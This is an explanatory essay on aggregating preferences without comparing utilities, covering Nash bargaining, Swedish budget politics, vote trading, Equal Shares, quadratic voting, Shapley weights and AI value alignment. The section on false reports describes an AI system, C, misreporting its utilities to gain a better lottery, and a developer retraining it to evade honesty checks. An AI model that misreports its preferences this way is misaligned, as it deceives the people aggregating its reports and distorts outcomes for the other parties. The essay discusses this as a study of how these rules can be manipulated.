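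These defaults affect the bargaining even when the parties agree, much as the disagreement point does in Nash's theory. Suppose a governing party wants to spend 130 on a programme, and the party whose votes it needs wants to spend 100. Each party prefers whichever amount is closer to its own figure, and the governing party can make one final offer. If last year's 90 continues by default, the other party will accept at most 110, which is as far from 100 as 90 is. If the default is 0, it will accept anything up to 200, so the governing party gets its 130.

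A harsh default therefore helps whoever makes the final offer. If the other party made that offer, the governing party would accept 100 to avoid getting 0. A default that continues last year's spending mostly helps parties that are content with it. The Swedish caretaker budget left research agencies without SEK 1.45 billion they had expected for 2027, and the Riksdag can restore the money only if enough parties agree.

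### Deals between parties

Bargaining lets parties act on the strength of their preferences without anyone measuring it. Suppose three equally large parties vote on a railway and a hospital, which they value as follows after subtracting their share of the costs.

| | Railway | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Party 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Party 3 | −2 | −2 |

If the parties vote on each project separately, both projects lose by two votes to one. But if the first two parties agree to support both projects, each of those parties gains 4. The first party only has to know that it wants the railway more than it minds the hospital to see that the deal is worthwhile. Multiplying all its values by a thousand would not change that.

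The deal is weak evidence about total utility, even if the three parties' numbers are on the same scale. In the table, the two projects together add 4 to the total. If each project lowered the third party's utility by 10 instead of 2, they would reduce the total by 12, and the other two parties would still make the same deal.

Such deals can also cycle, as divisions of money can. The third party can offer the first party the railway without the hospital. The first party would then get 5 instead of 4, and the third would lose 2 instead of 4. But the second and third parties would rather have neither project than the railway alone, which brings all three back to where they started.

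The Riksdag's single vote on the limits makes deals safer, because a party can't secure its partner's votes for the railway and then vote against the hospital. That protection is weaker if a majority can reopen the package later, as the opposition did in 2013. Swedish parties have also put deals in writing. In the January Agreement of 2019 and the Tidö Agreement of 2022, parties outside the government promised support in return for influence on policy.

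However, a party can make such deals only if others need its votes. In December 2026 the Sweden Democrats could negotiate with the government because their 62 votes would decide which budget won. The Left Party may care just as much about its own priorities, but it can't use its 30 votes to win concessions from a government that can pass its budget without them.

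## What the methods share, and whether they avoid comparing utilities

In all eight cases, the agents reach a decision without anyone stating how much one agent's gain counts against another's. Each method makes something else equal between the agents.

| Case | What the agents report | Does the result survive rescaling? | What counts equally instead | How a minority fares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
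| Borda count for moral theories | A ranking of the options | Yes | Rank steps, multiplied by credence | Its favourite usually loses, but its lower rankings can help a compromise win |
| Language model training | Choices between pairs of answers | Yes, if the choices stay the same | Comparisons | 49% can get nothing |
| Consensus value systems | Weights for values | No, it changes with the units | Each member's total weight | Has extra influence only if the formula favours outliers |
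| Votes on behaviour policies | Rewards, often inferred from behaviour | Yes | Shares of the volume of possible policies | Can veto the worst policies under some rules, gets nothing under others |
| Moral parliament | Votes and offers | Yes | Votes per unit of credence | Wins what it cares about most if it has something to trade |
| Equal Shares | Approved projects | Yes, with approval ballots | Virtual money | Gets a proportional share if its members want the same projects |
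| Colorado's quadratic voting | Votes bought with credits | Yes | Credits | Can put all its credits on one bill |
| Swedish parliament | Votes for whole budgets | Yes | One vote per member | Gets little unless a larger group needs its votes |

The condition for language models matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying an annotator's utilities would also change their choices.

Rules that are unaffected by rescaling utilities can still give very different results. For the three AI systems A, B and C, the Borda count picks x and the imaginary parliament picks y. The Nash product picks a mixture of 35% x and 65% y, and the max-quantile rule picks a mixture of 9% x and 91% y. None of these results changes if we rescale B's utilities, yet B's utility ranges from 0 to 6 across them. The rules themselves must therefore determine how much B counts.

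### Reading the weights off a choice

There is a mathematical argument that such rules compare utilities anyway. Suppose the agents can mix options, for example by drawing lots or dividing money. If we plot every available result as a point, with one coordinate for each agent's utility, this mixing ensures that the points form a shape without dents. A Pareto efficient result lies on the shape's outer edge, so we can lay a flat surface against the shape at that point. The tilt of the surface gives a weight for each agent, and with these weights, no available result has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the Pareto efficient one.

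In general, some weights may be zero, and a weighted sum that gives an agent zero weight can also have inefficient maxima. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove that a result is efficient exactly when it remains after a series of such maximisations, the last of which gives every agent positive weight. If the options are lotteries over a finite list, one maximisation with positive weights is enough.

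In the Nash result for A, B and C, for example, the agents gain 7.38, 3.92 and 6.08 if disagreement is worth 0 to each. A small change in one agent's utility changes the logarithm of the Nash product by that change divided by the agent's gain. The weights are therefore 1 divided by each gain, or about 0.135, 0.255 and 0.165. With these weights, the weighted sum is 3.00 for both x and y and 2.55 for z, so the Nash mixture of x and y has the highest possible weighted sum.

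Tripling B's utilities triples B's gain and cuts B's weight to 0.085, so the totals and the choice stay the same. On this view, the Nash product is unaffected by rescaling only because its hidden weights change to cancel the rescaling. Anyone who uses the rule acts as if they had decided that one unit for B is worth about 1.9 units for A.

The argument doesn't cover some choices between options that the agents can't mix, such as the compromise worth 5 to both theories in Newberry and Ord's example. It also doesn't cover inefficient results. If Equal Shares leaves enough money unspent to pay for a project someone approves, no set of positive weights justifies the outcome.

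### Power or welfare

A defender of these rules can accept the mathematics but deny that the weights reflect anything about welfare. The weights may only describe how a procedure divided power, as the terms of a wage settlement do. Che and colleagues interpret them as relative bargaining power in a series of negotiations.

The weights are also too indefinite to be a statement about who gains more. The Nash mixture maximises all three of these sums:

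| Weights for A, B and C | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135, 0.255, 0.165 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 3, 11, 9 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

A unit for A counts three times as much as a unit for C in the second row and a third as much in the third row. Every other mixture of x and y maximises the same sums, including the one that picks x for certain, which is B's worst option. So even as a measure of power, the weights leave out most of what B cares about here.

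The weights also depend on which options are available. Suppose z becomes unavailable, and disagreement still gives each system its worst available option. Disagreement is now worth 6 to A, 0 to B and 4 to C, and the Nash mixture changes to two thirds x and one third y. The weights become 0.375, 0.5 and 0.25. C's weight used to be larger than A's and is now smaller, although neither system's preferences have changed. Whether A or C gains more from x shouldn't depend on an option that nobody was going to choose.

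Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, quote an argument that any comparison based only on preferences must depend on other options, because the only evidence that someone strongly prefers x to y is how x and y compare with those options. They accept this argument and weaken Arrow's conditions accordingly. The only rule that then remains for lotteries is relative utilitarianism, which stretches each person's utilities to the same range and adds them.

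The critic's best response is to look at many decisions together. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that is coherent and never overrides a unanimous preference must use the same weights in all of them. If it also keeps those weights when the available options change, an observer could eventually work out its exchange rates from its choices. The group would then behave just like one that believed in those rates. It could avoid fixed exchange rates only by giving up some coherence between decisions, as many of the methods in the table do.

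### Comparing proportions

Economists also disagree about whether the Nash product involves interpersonal comparisons of utility. The standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green claims that it does not. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that comparisons return "through a back door".

Moving one percentage point of probability from y to x in the Nash mixture raises A's gain over disagreement by 0.54% and C's by 0.99%, and lowers B's by 1.53%. The Nash mixture is the point where these percentage changes sum to zero. Each percentage is meaningful on one agent's own scale, but the rule still weighs one agent's percentage against another's.

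This can matter a lot to the agents. If two people divide a cake, and one values it in proportion to size while the other values it at the square root of size, maximizing the Nash product gives the first person two thirds. The second person gets less because of diminishing returns or, in the usual interpretation, because they dislike risk. According to INET, there is no obvious reason why that should be fair.

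The essay goes further and counts any bargaining rule as comparing utilities if replacing one person with another who has different preferences can change the result. That standard is too broad, because it would also count majority voting, where replacing a voter can change who wins. Only rules that ignore almost everyone's preferences would count as avoiding comparison.

A better test is whether a rule's defenders would change the result if they learned that one agent had far more at stake. A developer who wants the highest average satisfaction should change it, because the Borda count behind the reward model was only a rough estimate of satisfaction. For that developer, treating each rank step as equal is an implicit comparison of utilities, and often a bad one. A city that uses Equal Shares need not change the result, because it gives residents equal money as equal citizens, however much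 one of them wants a playground. MacAskill and colleagues are in between, since they use Borda scores only because they have nothing better.

### Shapley's scaling factors

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley thought that bargaining could produce utility comparisons. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) considers how bargainers may compare utilities to find the outcome with the highest total or to divide the benefits fairly. Shapley accepted an outcome as the value of a game, meaning what the players can reasonably expect from it, only if the players' utilities can be scaled so that the outcome is both efficient and equitable.

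In the simplest case, where no group smaller than the whole can achieve anything, an equitable outcome gives everyone the same scaled gain. The Nash result for A, B and C passes this test because its weights make each system's gain count as 1, and the total of 3 is the highest available. Choosing y with certainty fails because dividing its gains of 6, 6 and 4 by those same numbers makes them equal, but gives x a total of 4.17 and y only 3.

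In a later printing, *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), Shapley calls comparability a "derivative concept" with an important but sometimes hidden role. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. The exchange rates are real features of the agreement, but nobody needed to know them beforehand, and we can't use them to judge whether the agreement is good for the world. He also argued that bargaining theory needs cardinal utilities, because bargaining tests how badly people want things as well as what they want.

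### Rough comparisons

It may be possible to compare people's well-being approximately, even if exact comparisons are impossible. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts from cases that hardly anyone disputes. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are dying of a haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no way to tell who is better off.

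His model therefore ranks some pairs of lives and leaves others unranked. He requires only that, for any person in any situation, a second person would be clearly better off in some situation and clearly worse off in another. The gaps may exist because we don't know the complete ranking, or because there is no fact about which life is better. In the cardinal version, one policy is better than another if it gives higher average wellbeing on every acceptable measure.

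For the three AI systems, this means checking a range of exchange rates. If A's and C's utilities are left unscaled, x has the highest sum as long as B's are multiplied by less than 5/3. Someone who knows only that the right factor for B is between 0.5 and 1.5 can choose x. If the range is 1 to 2, they can rule out z but can't decide between x and y. Pivato points out that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

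He also argues that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy is choosing between future selves with different personalities and preferences. Governments face the same problem when a policy changes what people want, and so do developers choosing which values to train into an AI system.

Clear cases are harder to find when the agents have little in common. We know what a fever does to Juan because our bodies are similar to his. Nobody has an equally obvious example for comparing a Kantian theory with a utilitarian one, and the range of acceptable exchange rates between moral theories may be too wide to rule anything out.

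Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) look for a basis for comparing utilities in behaviour. People can't perceive very small differences, so the smallest difference a person notices can serve as that person's unit of utility. If B's smallest noticeable difference is 0.5 and A's and C's are 1, B's utilities should count double, and y has the highest sum. Doubling B's utilities also doubles its smallest noticeable difference, so rescaling doesn't change the result, even though the method openly compares utilities.

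This may be a reasonable convention for people, whose senses have similar limits. But if an AI system could detect differences a thousand times smaller than a person can, it would count a thousand times as much, which few people would accept.

### High stakes and bad lives

If we multiplied B's utilities by a thousand to reflect a real difference in B's stakes, a plain sum would favour z by a wide margin, but every scale-invariant rule would give the same answer as before.

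If we instead subtract a thousand from all of B's utilities, B is miserable whatever happens. Maximin would choose z, B's favourite, because B is always the worst off. A scale-invariant rule can't take B's misery into account either. The first adjustment involves comparing utility differences and the second involves comparing utility levels, two kinds of comparison that Harsanyi distinguishes.

Credits and bargaining let an agent show that it cares more about one issue than another, but not that it cares more than someone else does. Bargaining can even worsen the position of the badly off. INET repeats an example from Amartya Sen, in which unemployed workers accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. The Nash product takes that alternative as the starting point, whether or not it is fair.

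An institution can still help such agents by giving them more votes or money, but it then needs evidence about their situation from outside the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting the people most directly affected by a harm judge whether an AI system's answers are harmful. It also considers giving copyright holders a veto when most users would like a model to reproduce protected stories. Both proposals require someone to judge who has most at stake or whose claims deserve protection.

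### False reports and changed preferences

The Nash product depends on honest reports. Suppose C falsely claims that y is worth 0 to it instead of 4. The product of the reported gains is then highest for a lottery that drops the compromise y and gives x a 2/3 chance and z a 1/3 chance, the same as a proportional lottery. C gets 6.67 instead of 6.08 by its true utilities, while A falls from 7.38 to 6.67 and B from 3.92 to 3.33.

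Voters are also tempted to misreport their utilities when a rule gives everyone's utilities the same range. A voter gains influence by rating every acceptable option at the top and every other option at the bottom. Misreporting is possible when the voters are people or AI systems that pursue their own goals, but not when they are moral theories.

Checking the reports for honesty may not be enough if someone can change the preferences being reported. C's developer could train C to be truly indifferent between y and z. C could then pass any honesty test, and the developer would get more of x.

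### Agents with different beliefs

So far the agents have disagreed about values but not about facts. Citing Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes everyone has the same beliefs. Critch studied what an efficient AI system would do for owners whose beliefs differ, and found that the weights it gives them can't stay fixed.

Suppose two owners share an AI system that will carry out one of two plans next month. Each owner values their own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. The first owner is 90% sure that it will rain before then, and the second is 90% sure that it won't. If they agree to toss a coin, each expects a value of 0.5. If they agree to carry out the first owner's plan if it rains and the second's if it doesn't, each expects 0.9.

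The general rule follows from writing out the weighted sum. Let wᵢ be owner i's initial weight, Pᵢ(o) the probability that owner i gave to an observation o, and uᵢ the owner's utility. After the system observes o, it should maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o],

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values according to each owner's beliefs. Each owner's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability they gave to what actually happened. If it rains, the first owner's weight becomes nine times the second's, whatever scales their utilities are on.

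Both owners want this arrangement in advance, but it can become very unequal. If the first owner were right in ten independent predictions of this kind, the weights would differ by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An outsider who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely would see no benefit over a coin toss, since exactly one owner gets their way in either case. The owners agree only because at least one of them is wrong, like the two duellists who each expect to win.

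### How many agents there are

Giving agents equal votes, credits or money requires counting them. People are usually easy to count, and moral theories can be weighted by credence instead. AI systems are harder to count because their owners can copy them.

Adding one copy of B lowers the share of x in the Nash mixture from 35% to about 4%, because B's gain now appears twice in the product. Adding two copies gives z three votes against two for x, so B's side wins under majority rule. Under Equal Shares, each copy would bring its own share of the budget. Copying B once also doubles the influence of B's utilities in a plain sum, without changing any of them. Deciding how to count copies is therefore much like choosing the exchange rate w.

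Counting all exact copies as one agent would stop owners from gaining votes simply by duplicating an agent. But an owner could make each copy slightly different, and a rule that merged similar agents would also take votes from people who happen to agree. Giving votes only to the people the systems serve would keep the number of votes stable, but it would leave out any AI systems whose own interests matter.

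### Whether AI should aggregate preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI should aim to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. One reason is that "preferences" can mean different things. When developers ask annotators which answer is more harmful, they get judgements about harm, not what the annotators want for themselves. If most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, a model trained on their equally weighted judgements will miss it too. An aggregation rule can still be useful for such data, but its result is only evidence about what matters.

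"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues for many AI systems, each following norms suited to its role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would respect its user's values without presuming to know them, and refuse to harm other people. The people affected would negotiate these norms. This avoids asking one system to optimise the preferences of all humanity, but it still requires aggregation, because the negotiators may disagree about the norms, and somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree.

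Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair on reflection. Developers still have to choose principles when a system learns values from data, he argues, because they must first decide whose behaviour it should learn from. He adds that rights are claims against the group and can't easily be aggregated. A rule that sums or multiplies everyone's preferences doesn't naturally account for them.

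John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should follow a process that aggregates everyone's complete values, including how much they care about each issue. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. John compares the process he proposes, "deep democracy", to the ideal behind quadratic voting and bargaining theory. It would prevent dictatorship and rule by a bare majority, and give unusual values some place in the long-term future. It would also protect against the risk of basing everything on a mistaken moral theory.

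The main difficulty is that more than one rule fits the ideal. Quadratic voting and the Nash product both respond to how much people care, but they can give different results. For decisions about the whole future, even the disagreement point is contentious. If failing to agree means humanity has no future, people who would prefer that outcome can refuse every bargain. If it means events continue on their present course, anyone content with that course has an advantage.

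John also argues that some futures may be astronomically more valuable than others by a person's own values, so securing at least a little of what they value most is important. But for someone who values resources in proportion to their amount, 1% of the future's resources for certain is worth no more than a 1% chance of all of them. Deep democracy has a clear advantage for that person only if they can also make deals. For instance, someone who cares about wild animal suffering might give up influence elsewhere if people who want to spread nature agree to do so in a way that causes less of it.

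Some critics conclude that trade is the better model, because people already make such deals without a central authority that collects everyone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar case against a single AI planner. They cite the Austrian economists' argument that no planner could gather and process enough information, and research finding that decentralised decisions can take exponentially less computation. They also doubt that any company able to build an impartial planner would have an incentive to, and warn that whoever controlled it would hold immense power.

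Trade also implicitly gives some people's utility more weight. Suppose two people have the same utility function, but one has twice as much money, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to that person. An ideal market then gives the richer person's utility twice the weight. Pivato makes the same objection to measuring utility in money, since a wealthy minority can buy the policies it wants. Redistributing wealth first would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide how much each person should start with.

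Markets also leave out anyone with nothing to sell, such as animals and future generations, and two parties can make a deal at a third party's expense. People can benefit from a playground or a clean river without paying for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Trade can replace central aggregation for many private choices, but a city still needs some rule for deciding which playground to build.
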